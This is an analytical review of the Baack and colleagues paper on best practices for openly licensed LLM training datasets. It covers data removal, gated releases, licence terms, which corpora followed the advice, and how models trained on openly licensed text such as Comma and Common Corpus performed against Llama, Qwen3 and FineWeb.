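Loakman and Lin recruited respondents in 2025 through university mailing lists, social media, industry contacts and a survey-exchange site. Most lived in Europe, and the percentages may not hold for any country's population. The result also doesn't show whether respondents would accept a CC BY licence as explicit consent. Even specialists can be unclear about licences. Loakman and Lin cite Dolma as an example of "ethically collected" data, in contrast to corpora built with little regard for the licences of the original works, but the documents in Dolma are not openly licensed.

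### Removing text after release

Baack and colleagues want builders to make it easy for people without technical training to find out whether their work is in a published dataset. If a writer then asks for her essays to be removed, the builder has to check that they are hers and locate every copy. A web address is enough to find the copies on her own site, but not those that other people reposted elsewhere.

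An identifier computed from the text itself, such as the International Standard Content Code mentioned in the paper, could help with reposted copies. Open Future considers an opt-out protocol based on this code promising because nobody can strip the identifier from a file. However, it reported that the protocol was not yet in active use and would need a registry.

After deleting the essays, the builder publishes a new version and encourages users to switch to it. Builders often post a dataset on several platforms and have to update each one. None of this affects copies that people have already downloaded or models that developers have already trained. Baack and colleagues list old versions that stay online as an open problem.

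The Pile included Books3, a collection of pirated books, and went offline under pressure from rights holders, as Tarkowski recounts for Open Future. Baack and colleagues still listed it as free to download in 2025, so copies had presumably stayed in circulation. A writer who used an open licence is in a weaker position than those rights holders, because her licence allowed people to make and share the existing copies.

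A builder can make removal more effective by publishing links instead of content. CommonPool links to its images, so when an owner deletes a picture, nobody who downloads the dataset afterwards will get it. But this makes the dataset much harder to reproduce. Lee and colleagues could retrieve images for only 9.8 million of the 12.8 million pairs in CommonPool's smallest release, a loss of about 23%. Links also break for ordinary reasons, which probably account for most of that loss.

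A builder who stores the text can limit the damage from removals by keeping a log of them, which could include a cryptographic hash of each deleted document. An auditor with an old copy could then confirm what the dataset used to contain without the builder republishing the deleted documents. Anyone without an old copy still could not repeat the original training run.

Baack and colleagues also worry that mass opt-outs would make open datasets less competitive, but they do not measure the effect on models. That effect presumably depends on which sites opt out, since losing a few thousand scattered pages would hardly matter to a corpus of a trillion tokens, whereas losing most news sites might. Models trained on FineWeb did better than those trained on the Common Pile, which Kandpal and colleagues attribute to FineWeb's larger pool of text and the stricter filtering it allows. This is one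 reason to expect that opt-outs, which also shrink the pool, would harm models somewhat, though the comparison cannot show by how much.

### Fixed, evolving and gated releases

EleutherAI had planned to keep the Common Pile fixed so that researchers could compare models. But Kandpal and colleagues released it as v0.1, called the number "a very clear statement of intent" and promised bigger and better versions. The two plans are compatible if each version stays fixed and later versions appear alongside it. People who want their text removed would then have to wait for the next version, and the old one would remain available.

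Pleias preferred continual revision, which it called "release often, release early". If anyone can correct the corpus, a wrong licence or a badly scanned page need not stay in it for years. Pleias also hoped to win over wary libraries and archives by improving the machine-readable text of their scans, which these institutions need for their own work. But when Baack and colleagues described the plan, the community meant to do this work did not exist, and a handful of people were doing most of it. Danish Dynaword, a more recent corpus, is also continually revised.

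Harvard's Institutional Data Initiative chose gated access for Institutional Books, which it released in the same week as the Common Pile. The collection contains almost a million public domain books from Harvard's library, or 242 billion tokens. Users must share their contact details and accept terms that prohibit commercial use, redistribution and any derivative that could substitute for the original. Mozilla offers a similar arrangement to many data owners through the Mozilla Data Collective, where providers set the conditions for using their datasets.

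Tarkowski argues for gating in his article for Open Future. He compares a dataset to public infrastructure, which somebody has to maintain and pay for. He argues that without conditions the largest companies would exploit the books, whereas gating lets Harvard negotiate with them for something in return. Harvard also learns from registration who is using the collection, which helps it build a community around the books. He thinks full openness suits EleutherAI, which gathers text from elsewhere, but that a library looking after its own collection has more reason to set conditions.

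The bargaining argument is the most persuasive of these. It fits the paper's principle of reciprocity, since a builder who gives everything away has little to bargain with. But a ban on commercial use affects start-ups as well as large companies. It may affect Google least, since the books were digitised through Google Books and Google presumably has its own scans.

### Terms of use

Institutional Books also conflicts with the paper's advice. Baack and colleagues tell dataset builders not to put restrictive terms on public domain works, and they list agreements that limit the use of digitised books as an obstacle to open data. By their definitions, this collection of nearly a million public domain books is neither openly licensed nor open access. It may also miss their third tier, replicable, because they assume that outsiders can access a replicable dataset's sources, which here are Harvard's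 own scans.

The paper's position is not entirely settled, though. Baack and colleagues accept gating when the people in the data ask for it, as with recordings of living singers. That reason doesn't apply to nineteenth-century books, because the people in them are dead. But the paper also leaves open, in discussing funding, whether dataset builders should limit access to prevent exploitation, which is roughly Tarkowski's argument.

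They add that builders should set terms only if they have a clear way to enforce them. Gating helps with enforcement. Harvard has no copyright in these books, so its power over users comes mainly from the agreement each of them accepts. Someone who received the files from another user would not have accepted that agreement, which gives Harvard a practical reason to forbid sharing.

Responsible AI Licences (RAIL) are harder to reconcile with the paper's idea of openness. They let people share software, models or data while forbidding particular harmful uses. Baack and colleagues present them as an example of emerging practice and report that about 40,000 software and model repositories and about 8,000 Hugging Face datasets use them. But a licence that forbids even one use, such as mass surveillance, fails the paper's "any purpose" test, however good the reason for the ban.

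The two can coexist if RAIL is meant for datasets outside the top tier. Baack and colleagues say that not every dataset needs to be open access, and some builders may reasonably care more about preventing misuse. But they never connect this to RAIL, and a reader could easily think RAIL suits a fully open corpus. They also give no example of anyone enforcing a RAIL licence, although they make enforcement a condition for having terms. EleutherAI and Pleias avoided these difficulties by adding no terms and leaving each document under its original licence.

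## Who used the advice and how the resulting models performed

Danish researchers made the clearest outside use of the paper by Baack and colleagues. In *Dynaword*, Enevoldsen, Jensen and colleagues (2025) describe Danish Dynaword, an openly licensed corpus of 4.8 billion tokens that anyone can help extend. They use the paper's three tiers to compare Danish datasets, because a dataset's licence sometimes covers only the packaging and not the text.

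The Danish version of the tiers differs slightly from the original. Its table puts Common Corpus and an older collection, Danish Gigaword, in the openly licensed tier but leaves the "replicable" column blank for both. In the original scheme, a dataset that outsiders cannot rebuild belongs in no tier. The Danish version separates replication, access and licensing, which is arguably more useful because a developer may want to know that a dataset is properly licensed even if nobody could rebuild it.

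Enevoldsen and colleagues are also stricter about records. They require a "traceable" licence, meaning one recorded with the reason it applies. For example, a record that labels *Alice in Wonderland* as public domain should also state that the book's author died in 1898, so that others can check the claim.

### Common Corpus's account of itself

Pierre-Carl Langlais, who led the work on Common Corpus, also helped write the paper. Langlais and colleagues list six of its recommendations and explain how their corpus follows each one:

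| Recommendation | How Common Corpus follows it, according to its makers | Reasons for doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Provide useful documentation | They describe the sources, the processing and key statistics | Enevoldsen and colleagues found no reproducible code for collecting the text |
| Follow and record preference signals | They give a web address and licence for the vast majority of the corpus | This covers recording, but not obeying signals such as robots.txt |
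| Increase diversity and involve local communities | The corpus has many languages and no machine translation | The entry mentions no local communities, and some of the YouTube transcripts are machine translations |
| Share advances | They released many of their tools | None found |
| Consider quality | They correct scanning errors and filter toxic text | Enevoldsen and colleagues found most of the Danish text unreadable |
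| Avoid highly sensitive data | They remove personal information | Their software finds about 85% of the texts that contain phone numbers |

All six items on the list come from the paper's advice on sourcing data. The list leaves out the paper's governance advice, including how people can have their text removed after release.

Enevoldsen and colleagues wanted to add the Danish part of Common Corpus to their own corpus but rejected it because the OCR was so poor. The finding is damaging but narrow, since the Danish part has only about 0.3 billion of Common Corpus's two trillion tokens. Enevoldsen and colleagues give the size of Common Corpus as 500 billion tokens, so they may have examined an earlier release.

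Researchers working on German and Dutch had related problems. Gienapp, Schlatt and colleagues (2025), in *The German Commons*, started from the 112 billion German tokens in Common Corpus and kept 70 billion after applying stricter licensing and quality criteria. They don't report how much of the loss was due to licensing and how much to quality. Van Oort and colleagues counted about eight billion Dutch tokens, mostly library material around 140 years old. A model that learned Dutch from this would know very little about the modern Netherlands. Common Corpus contains many languages, but in some of them the amount of usable modern text is much smaller than the total.

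Kandpal and colleagues say that Common Corpus does not keep full licence information for each document across all its sources. Langlais and colleagues say in one place that every item in it has a licence and in another that the vast majority do.

### Citation and influence

The Common Pile is closely connected to the paper, which Kandpal and colleagues cite only once, for the point that web scraping raises ethical concerns. Five of them helped write the paper, the team showed an early draft at the Amsterdam meeting, and Mozilla helped pay for the work. The influence mostly ran from the dataset to the advice, since the paper drew on what EleutherAI had learned while building the Common Pile.

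The Common Pile team followed some of the advice closely. For reciprocity, it sent transcripts back to the YouTube channels whose videos it used, according to Baack and colleagues. It did much less for linguistic diversity. The corpus is mainly English, and Kandpal and colleagues filtered out the remaining non-English text before training their models. The best-tested product of this effort therefore does nothing for the languages that the paper describes as badly under-represented. However, a single corpus can reasonably specialise, and using English made it easier to compare the models with others.

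Other builders follow similar practices without citing the paper. German Commons, a corpus of 154.6 billion tokens by Gienapp and colleagues, has a standard SPDX licence code for every document, as the paper recommends. Gienapp and colleagues also publish their code and a detailed datasheet. They don't cite the paper among their 69 references, and they take their definition of "openly licensed" from the Common Pile. Nguyen, May and colleagues (2025) don't cite the paper in *MixtureVitae* either, but they thank Stella Biderman, one of the paper's project leads, for advice on best practices for permissive datasets. The ideas seem to spread through datasets and personal contacts at least as much as through the paper, so a corpus that matches the advice is weak evidence that its makers read the paper.

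Independent criticism of the paper itself is scarce. The three corpus papers that cite it do not dispute its recommendations. Critics have mostly criticized the datasets instead. Weinberg, for example, asked how a model could ever credit the people who wrote its training text.

### Whether such models already existed

Baack and colleagues said in January 2025 that nobody had trained a model on such text at a meaningful scale. Whether they were right depends on whether "scale" refers to the size of the model or the amount of training text. They mention that Pleias had already trained models on Common Corpus, presumably the two that Langlais and colleagues later described. Both are small, with 350 million and 1.2 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that a model learns in training. But the larger one trained on the whole corpus and then on three passes through a filtered half of it, for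 a total of roughly five trillion tokens, which is more text than Meta used for Llama 2.

The results were modest. Langlais and colleagues say that their models perform comparably to others of their size, which is fair for MultiBLiMP, a test of grammar in many languages, where the smaller model scored 77.4% and beat three rivals. On two tests of everyday reasoning, each with two possible answers, it scored 50.9% and 53.3%, the lowest in its group and barely better than guessing. The larger model beat only OLMo 1B on those two tests, and OLMo was trained mostly on English text. So the premise was defensible if "meaningful scale" meant a model that people would choose to use, but rather doubtful if it meant the amount of training text.

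### The controlled comparison

Kandpal and colleagues, who made the Common Pile, ran a better test of the text itself. They trained identical models with 1.7 billion parameters on 28 billion tokens from each of several datasets, changing only the text, and gave each model seven multiple-choice tests. The table shows three of these: MMLU (academic and professional subjects), HellaSwag (choosing a sensible continuation of an everyday scene) and PIQA (physical common sense).

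| Training text | MMLU | HellaSwag | PIQA | Mean of all seven |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KL3M | 26.3 | 29.9 | 58.2 | 34.2 |
| Open License Corpus | 27.5 | 33.8 | 59.4 | 35.3 |
| Common Corpus | 27.0 | 33.6 | 61.0 | 35.7 |
| Common Pile, filtered | 29.5 | 39.9 | 65.8 | 39.2 |
| The Pile | 27.8 | 35.8 | 66.8 | 38.0 |
| OSCAR | 27.6 | 40.8 | 69.7 | 39.4 |
| FineWeb | 29.1 | 48.2 | 73.4 | 42.4 |

Only the first four datasets aim to be openly licensed. The means here are averages of the seven published scores. Kandpal and colleagues report averages 1.3 to 2 points higher, apparently because they include an eighth test that they say they left out. The ranking is the same either way.

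The Common Pile beat the other openly licensed datasets on every test. FineWeb beat it on five of the seven and tied on another, while the Common Pile led only on MMLU, by 0.4 points. FineWeb's lead was largest on HellaSwag. Kandpal and colleagues cite research showing that this test depends heavily on personal blogs, tutorials, and text about hobbies and sports. People rarely openly license that kind of writing, so careful filtering can't supply it.

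The comparison favored the Common Pile. Kandpal and colleagues had weighted its sources partly by scores on the same tests, and the other datasets had no such tuning. All the tests were also in English, which put the multilingual Common Corpus at a disadvantage. The Common Pile's 3.5-point lead over Common Corpus may therefore overstate the difference in text quality, though the Common Pile's text is probably still better.

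### Comma against Llama

Kandpal and colleagues then trained two larger models, both called Comma v0.1, with seven billion parameters each. They trained one on a trillion tokens and the other on two trillion, which allows a fairly direct comparison with Meta's Llama 1 and Llama 2 models of the same size. They evaluated the models on eleven tests, including two in programming, where a model got credit for a problem if any of ten attempts worked.

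| Model | Training tokens | Nine other tests | Two programming tests | All eleven |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comma v0.1-1T | 1 trillion | 58.9 | 36.0 | 54.7 |
| Llama 1 7B | 1 trillion | 59.9 | 23.9 | 53.4 |
| Comma v0.1-2T | 2 trillion | 60.6 | 42.9 | 57.4 |
| Llama 2 7B | 2 trillion | 62.1 | 27.3 | 55.8 |
| Qwen3 8B | 36 trillion | 69.1 | 81.0 | 71.3 |

Both Comma models beat their Llama counterparts on the overall average, but only because of their scores on the programming tests. On the other nine tests they were one to one and a half points behind. Their strength in programming makes sense, because programmers publish a lot of code under open licences. DeepSeekLLM, also trained on two trillion tokens, beat the larger Comma model with an average of 58.8.

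Baack and colleagues report that EleutherAI saw the Common Pile as a response to AI companies' claim that they could not train capable models without copyrighted material. Comma, which was trained on the Common Pile, is good evidence against that claim, but not evidence that openly licensed text can produce a leading model. The models it was compared with, Llama 1 and Llama 2, came out in 2023, and Qwen3 was far ahead by 2025.

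Qwen3 had 18 times as much training text as the larger Comma model, so its lead doesn't show that unlicensed text is better. But openly licensed text is hard to scale up. Filtering shrank the Common Pile from about 7.6 terabytes to 1.8, mostly because the team discarded a lot of code. At the rate in the team's figures, that leaves about 460 billion distinct tokens. To reach a trillion, they repeated many sources six times. For the second model they ran through the same mixture twice, using some sources up to 16 times, and Kandpal and colleagues think a mixture designed for two trillion tokens would do better. The supply is growing, though, with about half of the Common Pile dating from 2020 or later.

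### Better scores from looser sources

Later in 2025, Nguyen and colleagues got much better results from MixtureVitae, a collection of 211 billion tokens. They trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model on 300 billion tokens from each of several datasets. MixtureVitae beat both the Common Pile's training set and Common Corpus on average across ten general tests, and by the end of training it had overtaken FineWeb-Edu, a filtered version of FineWeb. The difference was largest in mathematics, where the MixtureVitae model solved 53% of GSM8K, a set of school word problems, compared with 6% for the Common Pile model and 2% for the Common Corpus model.

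Most of that advantage came from synthetic text. When the researchers removed the instruction and mathematics material, much of it written by other models, the GSM8K score fell from 47% to 3% in a shorter training run. Removing the web text lowered it only to 41%. The scores held up after the researchers removed test questions that also appeared in the training data, so memorised answers do not explain them. The experiment mainly shows that worked examples teach a small model mathematics, and it provides much less evidence about whether openly licensed prose can replace the rest of the web.

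MixtureVitae also falls short of the paper's strictest tier, and its makers call it "permissive-first" and "risk-mitigated" rather than openly licensed. They included some web pages because a search found a phrase such as "CC-BY-SA" and no restrictive phrase such as "all rights reserved". Evidence of this kind led the Common Pile team to check domains by hand. MixtureVitae's makers also included government websites without explicit licences, arguing that fair use would cover them. About an eighth of the collection is code from a dataset whose licence restricts some uses. They required the models that wrote the synthetic text to have permissive licences, but a model can have such a licence even if its training text was unlicensed. The Common Pile team excluded synthetic text for that reason.

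All these results date from 2025. Pleias has since significantly updated Common Corpus, according to *An Open Training Set For AI Goes Global*, so the scores above are for an older version.

A more recent model shows that developers still confuse the tiers. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026) describes Soofi S, which its developers trained largely on datasets from the chipmaker Nvidia. They say only one component falls short of a strict standard under which anyone must be able to redistribute every training token. That component is a commercially licensed corpus that supplied 1.3% of the tokens in the first phase of training. They defend the rest, which includes material from a successor to Dolma, as publicly obtainable, but being able to download a document doesn't give anyone the right to republish it.

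### The policy requests

Baack and colleagues also suggested measures that only governments could take. Of these, public funding has progressed most visibly, at least in Europe. The French Ministry of Culture supported Common Corpus, the Danish government funded Dynaword, and Germany's research ministry paid for part of German Commons. None of these projects attributes its funding to the paper. Baack and colleagues also wanted long-term funding to maintain datasets, but research grants usually end. The Common Pile relied partly on Mozilla and a venture capital firm, Sutter Hill Ventures.

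"Towards Best Practices for Open Datasets for LLM Training" proposed a safe harbour that would give dataset builders time to correct licensing errors before facing legal consequences, but did not specify how much time. Danish Gigaword, for example, would benefit. It included subtitles that seemed to be openly licensed but contained copyrighted text, which Enevoldsen and colleagues left out of their own corpus. A safe harbour would do less for projects like GEITje, a Dutch model that went offline after complaints about its training corpus, because that dispute was about whether the text could be used at all. The safe harbour was still only a proposal in June 2025, when Tarkowski called for similar protection.

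The paper also recommends that bodies such as the EU and public libraries certify which works are in the public domain. Dataset builders still do much of this themselves. Pleias applies its own criteria when no established institution vouches for a work. Gienapp and colleagues mostly trust the licences that national libraries and other public institutions state, without auditing them. This amounts to informal certification, but any mistake by a library carries over into the corpus. Creative Commons wants an EU registry, but it would record opt-outs rather than certify public-domain works.

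The most ambitious suggestion was to make public institutions use only open language models. If "open" meant the paper's top tier, these institutions would have had to accept much worse performance, since Comma was far behind Qwen3 in the 2025 results. The rule would also have excluded some governments' own projects. The Dutch state funded GPT-NL, which was trained partly on news articles that its makers cannot republish. Even the paper's lowest tier excludes data obtained through private agreements, so Dutch public bodies could not have used GPT-NL if the Netherlands had adopted the rule on those terms.
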